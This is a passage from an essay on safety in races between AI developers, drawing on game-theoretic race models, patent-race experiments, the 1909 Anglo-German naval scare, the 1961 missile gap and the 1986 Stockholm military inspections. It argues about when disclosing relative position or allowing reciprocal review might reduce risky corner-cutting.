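Customers, insurers or regulators might also reward safety they could see. Suppose each point of verified safety earned a company an extra *r*, whether or not it won. When nobody knows anyone's capability, equilibrium safety would rise from *m*/(2*e*) to *m*(1/2 + *r*)/*e*. With *m* = 1, *e* = 1 and an invented reward of *r* = 0.25, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Reciprocal review could provide the evidence for such rewards, and this benefit does not depend on what the rivals think of each other.

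*Racing to the Precipice* models information about capability, while a safety review is supposed to cover precautions, but the two are hard to separate even in this simple setting. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety, so anyone who sees a team's safety level can infer its capability. If *e* is 1 and South has chosen a safety level of 0.3 without expecting a review, North can calculate that South's capability is 0.6. A review of precautions alone would therefore reveal South's relative position. Real companies also differ in their values and habits, so the inference would be much rougher.

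### Races with some luck in them

In the original model, the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. Real research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the weaker side a chance. They were writing about states developing dangerous military technology, but kept nearly all of the earlier structure. If *k* is each side's score, North wins with probability

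1 / (1 + exp(−*d*(*k*ₙₒᵣₜₕ − *k*ₛₒᵤₜₕ))).

The number *d* measures how decisive a lead is. At *d* = 0 each developer has an even chance of winning, and as *d* grows, the chance that the developer with the higher score wins approaches 100%. If North is 0.2 points ahead, it wins 55% of the time at *d* = 1, 77% at *d* = 6 and 98% at *d* = 20.

Luck makes the near-tie much less frightening. Suppose that both capabilities are public and equal. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a company's chance of winning by ε*d*/4, and winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the gain is ε*des*/4. The cost is still ε/2. Setting these equal gives a safety level of

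*s* = 2/(*de*), again capped at 1.

At full enmity, tied rivals choose complete safety when *d* is 2, a safety level of 1/3 when *d* is 6, and 1/10 when *d* is 20. The original model, in which safety falls to zero, is the extreme case.

This changes the advice about secrecy. In a simulation with *m* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when *d* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Tied rivals who know they are tied respond strongly to luck, because a little luck greatly weakens the reward for a small cut in safety. Rivals who know only their own capabilities respond more slowly, because the gap between them is usually too large for a little luck to change who wins. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as private information at every value of *d*.

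Publicity also seems to raise the risk only modestly in this example. With the same *m* and *e* but no luck, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% under both conditions, and publicity adds less than 0.01 percentage points. The case for hiding relative position is therefore weaker than the 2013 result suggests, unless ability matters much more than cutting corners and the race is highly decisive.

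Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect races to become more decisive as they go on. Early in a project nobody knows which approach will work, so skipping a safety test brings little reliable advantage. Near the end, when the remaining steps are clear, a few weeks may decide who wins. By this reasoning, companies should exchange information about their positions early and be much more careful later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion.

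It is hard to say how decisive a lead is in the race between AI companies. Trends in pretraining loss suggest that a measured lead matters, but o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss because of better methods after pretraining. A company that is behind on one measure can still hope for a similar discovery, which gives it less reason to gamble on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, which fits AI companies better because several of them release powerful models within months of each other. The risk is higher in every condition because each company gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be cautious. With *m* = 1, *e* = 1, no luck and no information, the risk rises from 50% when only the winner's safety matters to 75% when both companies' safety matters equally.

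Other models suggest that a large lead does not always reduce risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases risk when enmity is high. A laggard that cannot bear to lose, and can't win by careful work, may gamble on something unsafe. Telling such a company that it is hopelessly behind could be as dangerous as telling it that it is close.

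### Disclosure with conditions attached

In all these models, rivals either have information or lack it. A company might instead reveal its position only to a rival that has already promised not to exploit what it learns. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studied how much such promises could achieve if they were perfectly binding.

They illustrate the problem with two countries on the edge of war. Country 1 offers to split a territory, but doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength and get a better offer. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed the army would learn which. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place gains Country 1 two points and an attack on the wrong place loses it three. Without an inspection, Country 1 has a 50% chance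 of guessing correctly and would lose half a point on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack and gain two. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and if Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, they go to war.

The refusal is interesting because economists have shown that parties who can prove the truth often end up revealing all of it. The strongest reveal their strength, everyone assumes that those who stay silent are weaker, the next strongest then reveal theirs, and so on. This process, called unravelling, fails here because disclosure exposes something besides strength. Unravelling would also complicate any attempt to publish only reassuring facts about an AI race. If an assessor promised to announce large leads and keep quiet about near-ties, both companies could infer from its silence that they were close.

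DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment. Country 2 would let the inspectors in if Country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point, and would otherwise reveal nothing and prepare to fight. They prove that, with such commitments, any feasible outcome can be stable if it gives every party at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it. That includes every outcome that could not be improved for one party without hurting another. Unconditional disclosure cannot guarantee that these outcomes can be stable.

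The order of events matters in a race too. If *m* = 1 and *e* = 1 again, and South knows only that its own capability is 0.4, it has a 40% chance of being ahead. If it races, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If both companies bind themselves to complete safety before comparing capabilities, the more capable one still wins, and South's expected payoff rises to 0.4. Both companies gain from signing, whatever their capabilities. But once South learns that it is slightly behind, the agreement is worth nothing to it, and a small secret cut in safety would win it the race. The companies would therefore have to commit before they learned who was ahead, and the commitment would have to hold afterwards.

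Computer programs can plausibly make such commitments, because one program can read another's code and cooperate only if the other would cooperate with it. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. A cheat can exploit this, but in DiGiovanni and Clifton's version it can gain at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

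DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment their result requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code or a full commitment strategy may be impractical. A contract is the nearest substitute, but a court might take years to enforce it, and antitrust law might forbid a promise to go slowly. Two companies could still copy part of the idea by agreeing, before an evaluator compares their models, on what each would do after every possible finding.

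### Patent races in the laboratory

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a two-stage patent race in which the leader invests more than the follower, and both speed up if the follower catches up. Experiments can test whether people playing for money behave this way.

Daniel Zizzo's experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), gave the theory only limited support. Tied players invested more as they got closer to the finish. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and a wider gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, later examined races that continued after each prize. It found that investment was highest when rivals were close and that in most versions one side gradually established a lasting lead.

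The most detailed figures come from *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), which reports on 470 experimental races among 94 people in Montreal. Two players raced to collect 16 points and win a prize of 20 units of experimental money. In each round they could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units, and both received a bonus point if both had invested. Some races started from 0 to 4 points and others from 8 to 12, and the players could always see each other's position. The table gives their average effort per round, out of a maximum of 2.

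| Position at the start of the round | Longer races | Shorter races |
|---|---|---|
| **Behind** | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| **Ahead** | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| **Tied** | 1.65 | 1.76 |

Tied players invested most, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that a player two or more points behind will give up at once and that the leader will then cut its effort to 1. Many followers kept investing anyway, although players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. If a company's managers are equally reluctant to accept defeat, a large lead may not reassure the leader as much as *Racing to the Precipice* implies.

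Ties were also wasteful. In the longer races, two players who started level and followed the theory would earn 10.4 units between them, when they could earn 16.8 by investing less aggressively. The theory predicts no such waste when one player starts two points ahead, because the follower drops out. In the experiment, Kassab and Xie found some waste in both kinds of race, but significantly more after a level start.

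Raising the stakes makes tied rivals invest more in getting ahead. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, had 86 people in Zurich buy a chance of moving one technological step ahead of a partner. A leader earned 200 points a round. Tied players earned 100 each in one version and nothing in the other, so getting ahead mattered much more in the second. In that harsher version, tied players bought about 10 percentage points more chance of success when they expected a long game, an increase of 35%, and about 6 percentage points more when they expected a short one. Laggards invested less in the harsher version, particularly in short games. This is broadly what one would expect if enmity affects close rivals most.

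These players spent money to move faster, and none of them could cause a disaster. A player who spends more when tied would not necessarily skip a safety test, though the motive is similar. Players in both experiments could also see the state of the race from the start, so the results cannot show how people react when they suddenly learn of a hidden gap.

An experiment by Silipo, which Kassab and Xie summarize, comes closer to the choice facing companies that might agree to hold back. Players could set their research spending together or compete. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Two evenly matched AI developers might likewise agree on restraint fairly easily while the goal is distant, and would then need the closest verification as they got close to it.

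## Two arms races in which the gap became known

The players in these experiments could always see the score, but rival governments usually have to guess how they compare. Twice in the twentieth century, a leading power discovered that it had badly overestimated the country behind it. In 1909 Britain ordered extra battleships because ministers feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published timetable. In 1961 American analysts found from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had thought. Both leading powers still built heavily, even though they had better information before they settled how much to build.

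### The naval scare of 1909

HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in December 1906, was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that naval planners began to measure fleets mainly by ships of its type. Germany published its building timetable in its Fleet Laws, so the British Admiralty thought it knew how many dreadnoughts to expect. In the autumn of 1908 Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché in Berlin, reported that the German navy had promised contracts for two ships about six months early and that builders were already collecting material.

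Some German yards would not let Heath in, so the Admiralty turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused him too, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the contract was due. The historian Matthew Seligmann concludes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the reports of early contracts were accurate. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, confirmed them in parliament at the end of March 1909. He said he had wanted a better price and that the yards still had until 1912 to deliver.

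The Admiralty mistakenly assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early. The table compares its forecasts with what happened, using figures from Seligmann and from a debate in Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament.

| | British forecast of German dreadnoughts | Ships Germany had finished |
|---|---|---|
| **End of 1910** | 9 | 5 |
| **Spring 1912** | 17, possibly 21 | 10 |

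Britain expected to have 18 of its own by the spring of 1912, so a German total of 21 would have put it behind. Germany actually had ten, even fewer than the 13 that British planners had expected before the scare.

Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, later explained his mistake. Germany paid for its large warships in four yearly instalments. The first two instalments for each ship in the 1908 programme came to nearly £1.3 million, almost as much as the first three for each 1906 ship. Either Germany was building faster or it was building bigger ships. McKenna inferred that it was building faster, but the new battleships were larger and cost £2.3 million each, compared with £1.8 million for the first German dreadnoughts. Knowing each ship's size and delivery date would have settled the question.

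The Admiralty also overrated German shipyards. Its head of intelligence thought that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in 30 to 36 months, when German yards took 36 to 40. British officers had toured the Krupp company's gun works and seen huge new workshops, but much less of the late armour deliveries and hasty design changes that delayed ships. Seeing the most impressive part of a rival's operation had made the British more worried, and a visitor who tours an AI company's new data centre could overestimate that company in the same way.

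### Britain's response

Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909 it committed to four, with four more to follow if they proved necessary, while a popular slogan demanded "We want eight and we won't wait." According to Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*, McKenna confirmed the second four on 26 July and also cited new battleships planned by Italy and Austria.

By then the government had known the German position for four months. On 29 March the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that Germany had said it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. Grey accepted this as an honest statement of intent. But he pointed out that intentions could change, that Germany could stockpile gun mountings without breaking its word, and that nobody had told him what type of ship it would build or how many might appear in 1913 and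 1914 (Hansard, 1909). Germany had answered truthfully about its present intentions, but the British still worried about how fast it could build later.

It is therefore hard to say how much difference ignorance made. McKenna argued in 1911 that the four extra ships had mostly changed the timing of orders. Britain had ordered eight, five and five dreadnoughts in three successive years, when it might otherwise have ordered six each year, for the same total of 18. On his account, the scare brought two ships forward by a year or two and added none to the total. He had an obvious interest in playing down the error, though Britain's longer-term target did depend on the fleet size set by German law, which was public.

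Historians also disagree about whether the Admiralty's fear was genuine. Seligmann quotes Nicholas Lambert's view that the Admiralty exploited public fears of Germany for political and budgetary advantage, but thinks the Admiralty was sincere. McKenna had built his reputation on cutting military spending and risked it by asking for more ships. Naval intelligence was also still repeating the claim about early contracts in 1913, in an internal document not written for the public. The dispute matters because better information could have reassured the Admiralty only if its fear was real.

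The damage to trust between the two sides is easier to see. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes an atmosphere in which the British suspected secret shipbuilding and Germans feared an imminent British attack. But the scare did not immediately set off a spiral of orders. Grey said in 1911 that the British orders had not led Germany to spend more, because it had settled its last increase in 1908.

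### The exchange that never happened

Grey had proposed a remedy in the same speech of March 1909. The two admiralties would exchange figures on their spending and the progress of their ships, perhaps through their naval attachés. He said the admiralties had to deal with each other directly, because figures passed through a chain of diplomats would never remove suspicion. The proposal grew to include visits by attachés to the shipyards. This was a confidence-building measure in the narrow sense, since neither navy would have had to give up a ship.

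Visits would have been most useful if they were regular, because it takes at least two to judge how fast a rival is moving. An attaché admitted to the Danzig yard early in 1909 would have seen a keel that should not have been there yet, and his report would have confirmed the Admiralty's fears. If he had gone back every few months, he could have seen how slowly the ship was growing.

The benefits were unequal, however. German officials maintained that they built for their own needs and would build the same number of ships whatever Britain did. If so, they had little use for British figures. Britain openly set its programme by Germany's, so German figures could have saved it a lot of money. Grey acknowledged that any wider naval arrangement would have to accept British superiority, and that the German public might accuse its government of helping Britain to maintain it. Britain also had other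 navies to watch, so it could not plan around Germany alone.

In August 1910 a new British attaché, Captain Hugh Watson, took up the idea enthusiastically. He discussed it with Tirpitz and raised the prospect of an agreement with every senior German he met. According to *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024), the Foreign Office reprimanded Watson for meddling in a political matter and the Admiralty disowned him. The failed attempt to build confidence left Watson, the man best placed to try again, increasingly suspicious of Tirpitz.

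The governments themselves got further. In spring 1911 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, rejected limits on armaments but accepted an exchange of information. William Peel, a member of Parliament, asked Grey what purpose an exchange could serve without limits. Grey replied that removing distrust could itself reduce spending, according to Hansard (1911). The next day McKenna announced that the two countries had agreed to the exchange in principle, according to the Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911).

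The details were harder to settle. Two weeks later Peel asked whether the exchange would come before or after Parliament received the navy's yearly budget, and a minister declined to say (Hansard, 1911). The order mattered. Suppose each country plans four ships. If they exchange plans before either has fixed its budget, British ministers could see the German figure and raise their own to six, and German ministers would regret disclosing it. If they exchange plans afterwards, neither can exploit the other's figure that year, but neither can use it to justify a cut.

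That summer the Agadir crisis, a confrontation over Morocco, brought the two countries close to war. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to seek a broader settlement, but Germany went ahead with another expansion of its fleet. In April Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, told Parliament that talks on exchanging information were still in progress, though Hansard (1912) gives only his brief reply. No exchange took effect before war broke out in 1914.

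1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* argues that arms control talks had no chance of success, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. This is persuasive about limits on the fleets, but less clearly true of the information exchange, which both governments had accepted in principle. They may have erred by discussing the exchange alongside fleet sizes and a political settlement, so that it stalled when those talks did. AI companies could avoid this by agreeing on visits before they agree on a slowdown.

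### How the missile gap disappeared

Half a century later, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite with a similar rocket that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

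American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding many missile sites, but they had covered too little of the country to rule out others. The flights over the country ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August, the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a satellite that dropped its photographs in a capsule for an aircraft to catch in mid-air. One successful mission could photograph more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

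By late summer 1961, analysts had clear pictures of most of the areas where they expected to find missiles. The early Soviet missile was enormous and needed large launch sites near railways, which were hard to hide from a satellite. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the programme was going slowly.

| | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers |
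|---|---|
| **American estimate, June 1961** | 50 to 100 |
| **American estimate, September 1961** | 10 to 25 |
| **Number historians now usually give** | about 4 |

The midpoint of the estimate fell by about three quarters in three months but was still too high. Air Force intelligence dissented in September, keeping a higher number. The photographs were much better evidence than anything the Admiralty had in 1909, because analysts could search whole regions and rule out suspected sites instead of inferring the size of the Soviet force from budgets and factories.

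### From private knowledge to a public speech

Some American officials had doubted the gap much earlier. In January 1961 President Eisenhower told Congress in his last State of the Union message that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction. The following month Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap. Kennedy had just won an election in which the gap was an issue, and when McNamara's remark became public, the White House disowned it.

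On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, made the matter public in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He listed American forces, including about 600 heavy bombers and six submarines carrying Polaris missiles. He said the United States could still hit back after a surprise attack with forces "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He made it clear that the government no longer believed Soviet boasts, though he did not publish the photographs or the new estimate.

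The speech came during a crisis over Berlin, where Khrushchev had threatened to end Western rights of access. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's head of intelligence, explained the reasoning in his memoir *To Move a Nation* (1967). Officials worried that exposing Khrushchev's bluff would push the Soviet Union to build faster. But they thought it more dangerous to let him keep believing the bluff worked, since he might then press too hard over Berlin. Hilsman adds that the United States briefed its allies, including some it believed Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same thing from its own agents.

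Khrushchev announced two decisions before the speech that might otherwise look like responses to it. On 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, he withdrew his end-of-year deadline over Berlin. The same day he announced the test that the Soviet Union carried out on 30 October, of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded.

### What the leader built

The American missile build-up continued after the new estimate of September 1961, which suggests that fear of falling behind was not its main cause. Kennedy had already asked Congress in March for more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles, a new land-based type, twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titan II missiles and 656 Polaris missiles at sea, 1,710 in all.

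The new information may have restrained the programme somewhat, since the Air Force had wanted many more Minuteman missiles. But in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball attributes the numbers the administration chose largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the armed services and Congress. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes a meeting at which Kennedy's advisers argued for fewer missiles. McNamara agreed with their analysis but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

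McNamara gave a different explanation in a 1967 speech. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. It had planned for what the Soviet Union might build by the later 1960s, but the Soviet Union built less. The United States faced the same problem as Grey, because satellites could count existing launchers but could not show how many the Soviet Union planned to build in 1965. McNamara and Ball may both be right, because uncertainty about the future also gave every military service an argument for a bigger budget.

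The formal models of racing suggest that a leader with a large, known lead has room to be more cautious. That didn't happen here, perhaps because American leaders did not think they could safely give up any of their lead. They wanted it in order to deter an attack on Berlin and survive a surprise attack at home. An AI company that learned it was a year ahead might likewise use the year to attract customers or investors.

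### Whether exposure led to the missiles in Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He planned 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba but little of it from Soviet soil. This was a quick and fairly cheap way for the weaker side to narrow the gap. The United States discovered the sites in photographs that October, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

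Hilsman connected the decision to the American disclosure. In his view, Khrushchev had been getting some of the benefits of a large missile force without paying for one, and Gilpatric ended that. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein make the related argument in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that American efforts to intimidate Khrushchev, including public claims of superiority, helped provoke the deployment they were meant to deter.

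Other historians emphasize the defense of Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that his main aim was to protect Cuba, though he added that the missiles would also have evened the balance of power. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, in *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), take his commitment to the Cuban revolution seriously as a motive. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which could reach the Soviet Union.

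Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, but Gilpatric's speech showed him, his allies and his rivals that the Americans knew it too. That probably made a quick remedy more attractive. But he had reasons to want a stopgap even without the speech, because he could see that Minuteman was coming and that his own replacement for the first Soviet missile was behind schedule. The threat to Cuba would also have existed without the speech, and seven months passed between the speech and the decision, so exposure looks more like a contributing cause than the main one.

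The Cuban case suggests that how a gap is disclosed matters. If a reviewer privately tells a leading AI developer that its rival is far behind, the leader may feel less need to hurry. If the leader then announces the result, the rival may lose investors and staff, and its managers may want something dramatic to win them back. Secrecy can also be dangerous, as Hilsman's colleagues saw, because a lagging developer that thinks its bluff is working may take risks as a result.

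The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles from Cuba but did not accept its inferiority. It kept building intercontinental missiles through the 1960s and passed the American number around the end of the decade. The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967. Soviet leaders might have sought equality even if nobody had exposed their weakness, but the American lead gave them no reason to give up. The two governments began formal talks on limiting these weapons only in 1969, when their forces were nearly equal in number.

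## Military inspections in Europe after 1986

Satellites let each superpower count the other's missile launchers, but a photograph of tanks gathering near a border could not show whether they were there to practise or attack. From 1975 European governments tried to settle such doubts by announcing large exercises in advance, and from 1987 they also let officers from the other side come and check. The inspections went well while relations between East and West were improving. In February 2022 Ukraine used a later version of the rules to ask Russia about the troops on its border. Russia refused to discuss them and invaded 13 days after the request.

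### From notice to inspection

The 35 governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 had to announce their largest military exercises, but each host could decide whether to invite foreign observers, and nobody had a right to inspect. According to Jane Sharp in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1988), East and West quarrelled about compliance for the next ten years.

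Negotiators from the same 35 countries met in Stockholm in January 1984 to write stronger rules. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted specific measures, and the two sides spent 18 months arguing about which to discuss. The Soviet Union did not signal that it would accept inspectors until late summer 1986. The conference finished that September, after delegates stopped its clock to avoid missing their deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before given foreign powers an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

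The table compares the two sets of rules, using the text and introduction in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet territory covered** | A strip 250 km deep along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| **Exercises that need notice** | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
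| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days |
| **Observers** | The host may invite them | The host must invite every state if 17,000 troops take part |
| **Forecast of the year's exercises** | None | Due by 15 November of the year before |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

Landings from the sea and parachute assaults had lower thresholds of 3,000 troops for notice and 5,000 for observers. A government could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed it in the previous November's forecast, and exercises of more than 75,000 needed another year's notice. These two rules went slightly beyond confidence-building in the narrow sense, because a government that missed the deadline had to cancel or shrink the exercise. They were a compromise between the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which wanted to cap the size of exercises,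 and NATO, which wanted hardly any constraints.

Each country could send two observers as guests of the host country, which drove them around, briefed them daily with maps, and could keep them away from sensitive sites. The host also had the right to approve their binoculars.

Inspectors had much more freedom. A government that doubted another's compliance could pick an area, state its reasons and demand a visit. The host had to agree within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request. It could not delay the visit by disputing the reasons. The team had up to four members, who could split into two groups and search the area for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. They could use their own maps and cameras. No host had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country.

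### The first inspections

The United States was the first to use this right, inspecting a Soviet exercise north-east of Minsk from 28 to 30 August 1987. The request had to give the area's coordinates, the team's means of transport and its preferred point of entry. Soviet officers had to accompany the Americans throughout, but the Americans could return to any part of the area as often as they liked. The United States then had to send its report to every country that had signed the document, so the Soviet Union's allies and neutral countries such as Sweden would read the same findings as NATO.

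By late April 1988, the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two, while the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one. A British defence minister told Parliament that no team had found evidence of a breach (Hansard, 1988). That August, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops in East Germany, according to *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988), a report by the East German news agency ADN.

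The observer rules also changed behaviour quickly. NATO sources said in January 1987 that the Warsaw Pact had invited Western observers to nine exercises that year, more than in the previous ten years combined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Sharp records early complaints from Western observers, who thought their hosts in Czechoslovakia could have done better, and from Eastern observers, who objected to late Western reports that April. But by the autumn, Eastern observers were describing conditions at Western exercises as excellent.

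### What the inspectors could see

The rules were meant to expose preparations for a surprise attack. An attack on the scale that NATO and the Warsaw Pact feared would have needed far more than the 13,000 troops that required six weeks' notice, and an army cannot easily hide whole divisions moving towards a frontier. Any such movement without notice was suspicious in itself. A government that announced an exercise had to state the dates, the map coordinates and the number of troops, tanks and heavy guns, so inspectors could compare these details with what they saw without having to judge anybody's intentions.

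The rules had an obvious gap: they did not require advance notice of exercises that came as a surprise to the troops themselves, which armies sometimes hold to test how soldiers respond to an unexpected order. The host had to announce such an exercise only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. An attacker could have exploited those three days. But a worried neighbour could demand an inspection as soon as the exercise began and have its officers in the country within 36 hours, unless the host had already accepted three inspections that calendar year.

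Inspectors had no right to look inside military vehicles, aircraft, ships or defence installations. They could count the tanks in a field but could not measure the armour or find out how accurately the guns fired. The rules did not cover air forces and navies that exercised on their own. Leaving out the design and quality of weapons did little harm, because a neighbour who feared invasion cared more about how many tanks there were and where they were going. A reviewer of an AI model cannot separate safety from capability so easily.

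The inspections also avoided the question of which alliance was stronger. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had failed to settle that question during most of 15 years of separate talks on cutting forces in central Europe. NATO claimed that the Warsaw Pact had 150,000 to 200,000 more troops in the region than it admitted. The Stockholm agreement required no agreed total, because governments reported one exercise at a time and inspectors checked that exercise. Before 1914, the British and German governments had discussed exchanging naval information alongside fleet limits and agreed on neither, so keeping inspections separate from force limits at Stockholm was probably an advantage.

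The United States had demanded inspections most loudly, but it still worried about being inspected in return. In the 1987 talks on intermediate-range missiles, it proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union surprised American officials by accepting, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Another chapter of the SIPRI yearbook reports that the US Defense Department, which had until then championed comprehensive monitoring, concluded during those talks that the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors observe all relevant American activities might outweigh the benefits. An AI company might likewise call for full access to its rivals' laboratories and lose enthusiasm once a rival agreed in exchange for the same access.

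### Whether the inspections caused restraint

Limits on weapons followed soon after the Stockholm agreement. On 18 September 1987, less than three weeks after the inspection near Minsk, the two superpowers agreed in principle to eliminate their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that December. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw and cut Soviet forces without waiting for an agreement. Two years later, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

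All of these steps may have had the same political cause, even though they match the progression that supporters of confidence-building hope for. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the Soviet acceptance of inspectors to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, who together overcame opposition from the armed forces and the KGB. Gorbachev also had an economic motive for every later step, because he wanted to move money from the military to civilian industry. On this view, the inspections were an early sign of a change in Soviet policy that would have led to restraint even without them.

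*Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), by the Canadian researcher Marie-France Desjardins, made a more general case for scepticism and warned against overselling the European experience to other regions. Governments that badly distrust each other tend to reject any measure intrusive enough to reassure them, while governments on good terms have less need of one. The decade after Helsinki fits this argument fairly well, because relations between the superpowers became much worse even though the notice rules were in force throughout.

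James Macintosh, also writing in Canada in 1996, gave confidence-building a larger role in *Confidence Building in the Arms Control Process*. He argued that negotiating and carrying out such measures can help change how officials think about security when governments are already becoming dissatisfied with old policies. Sharp took a similar position in 1988, writing that the Stockholm measures "reflect and reinforce" cooperation that already existed. She also treated the inspection quota as a useful precedent for the talks on troop cuts.

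The Soviet Union may also have accepted inspections at Stockholm to secure talks on disarmament. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, an American delegate said that Soviet leaders wanted a European disarmament conference and knew they would not get one without first agreeing on confidence-building. If the delegate was right, accepting inspections was a condition for talks about limits, so the inspections would have mattered even if inspectors learned nothing.

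When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle on a missile treaty, only two Stockholm inspections had taken place, one American and one British, and the draft treaties were already months old. The inspectors' findings therefore cannot explain much of the missile treaty, though the Soviet decision to let them in may have made the treaty's far more intrusive inspections easier to accept.

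The case is somewhat better for the conventional forces treaty, because by then officers from both alliances had several years of experience with inspections. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors preparing for their first visit under that treaty, in July 1992, were briefed on findings from inspections under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement. This is good evidence that the earlier visits made the limits easier to verify, but weaker evidence that they made anyone want limits, because communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe in 1989 and Soviet troops were already going home when the treaty was signed.

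The inspections probably helped governments that already wanted restraint to achieve it sooner and trust it more. AI developers whose leaders say they would slow down if others did are in a roughly similar position, and review could help them for the same reason. Nothing in the European record suggests that review would persuade a developer determined to win.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

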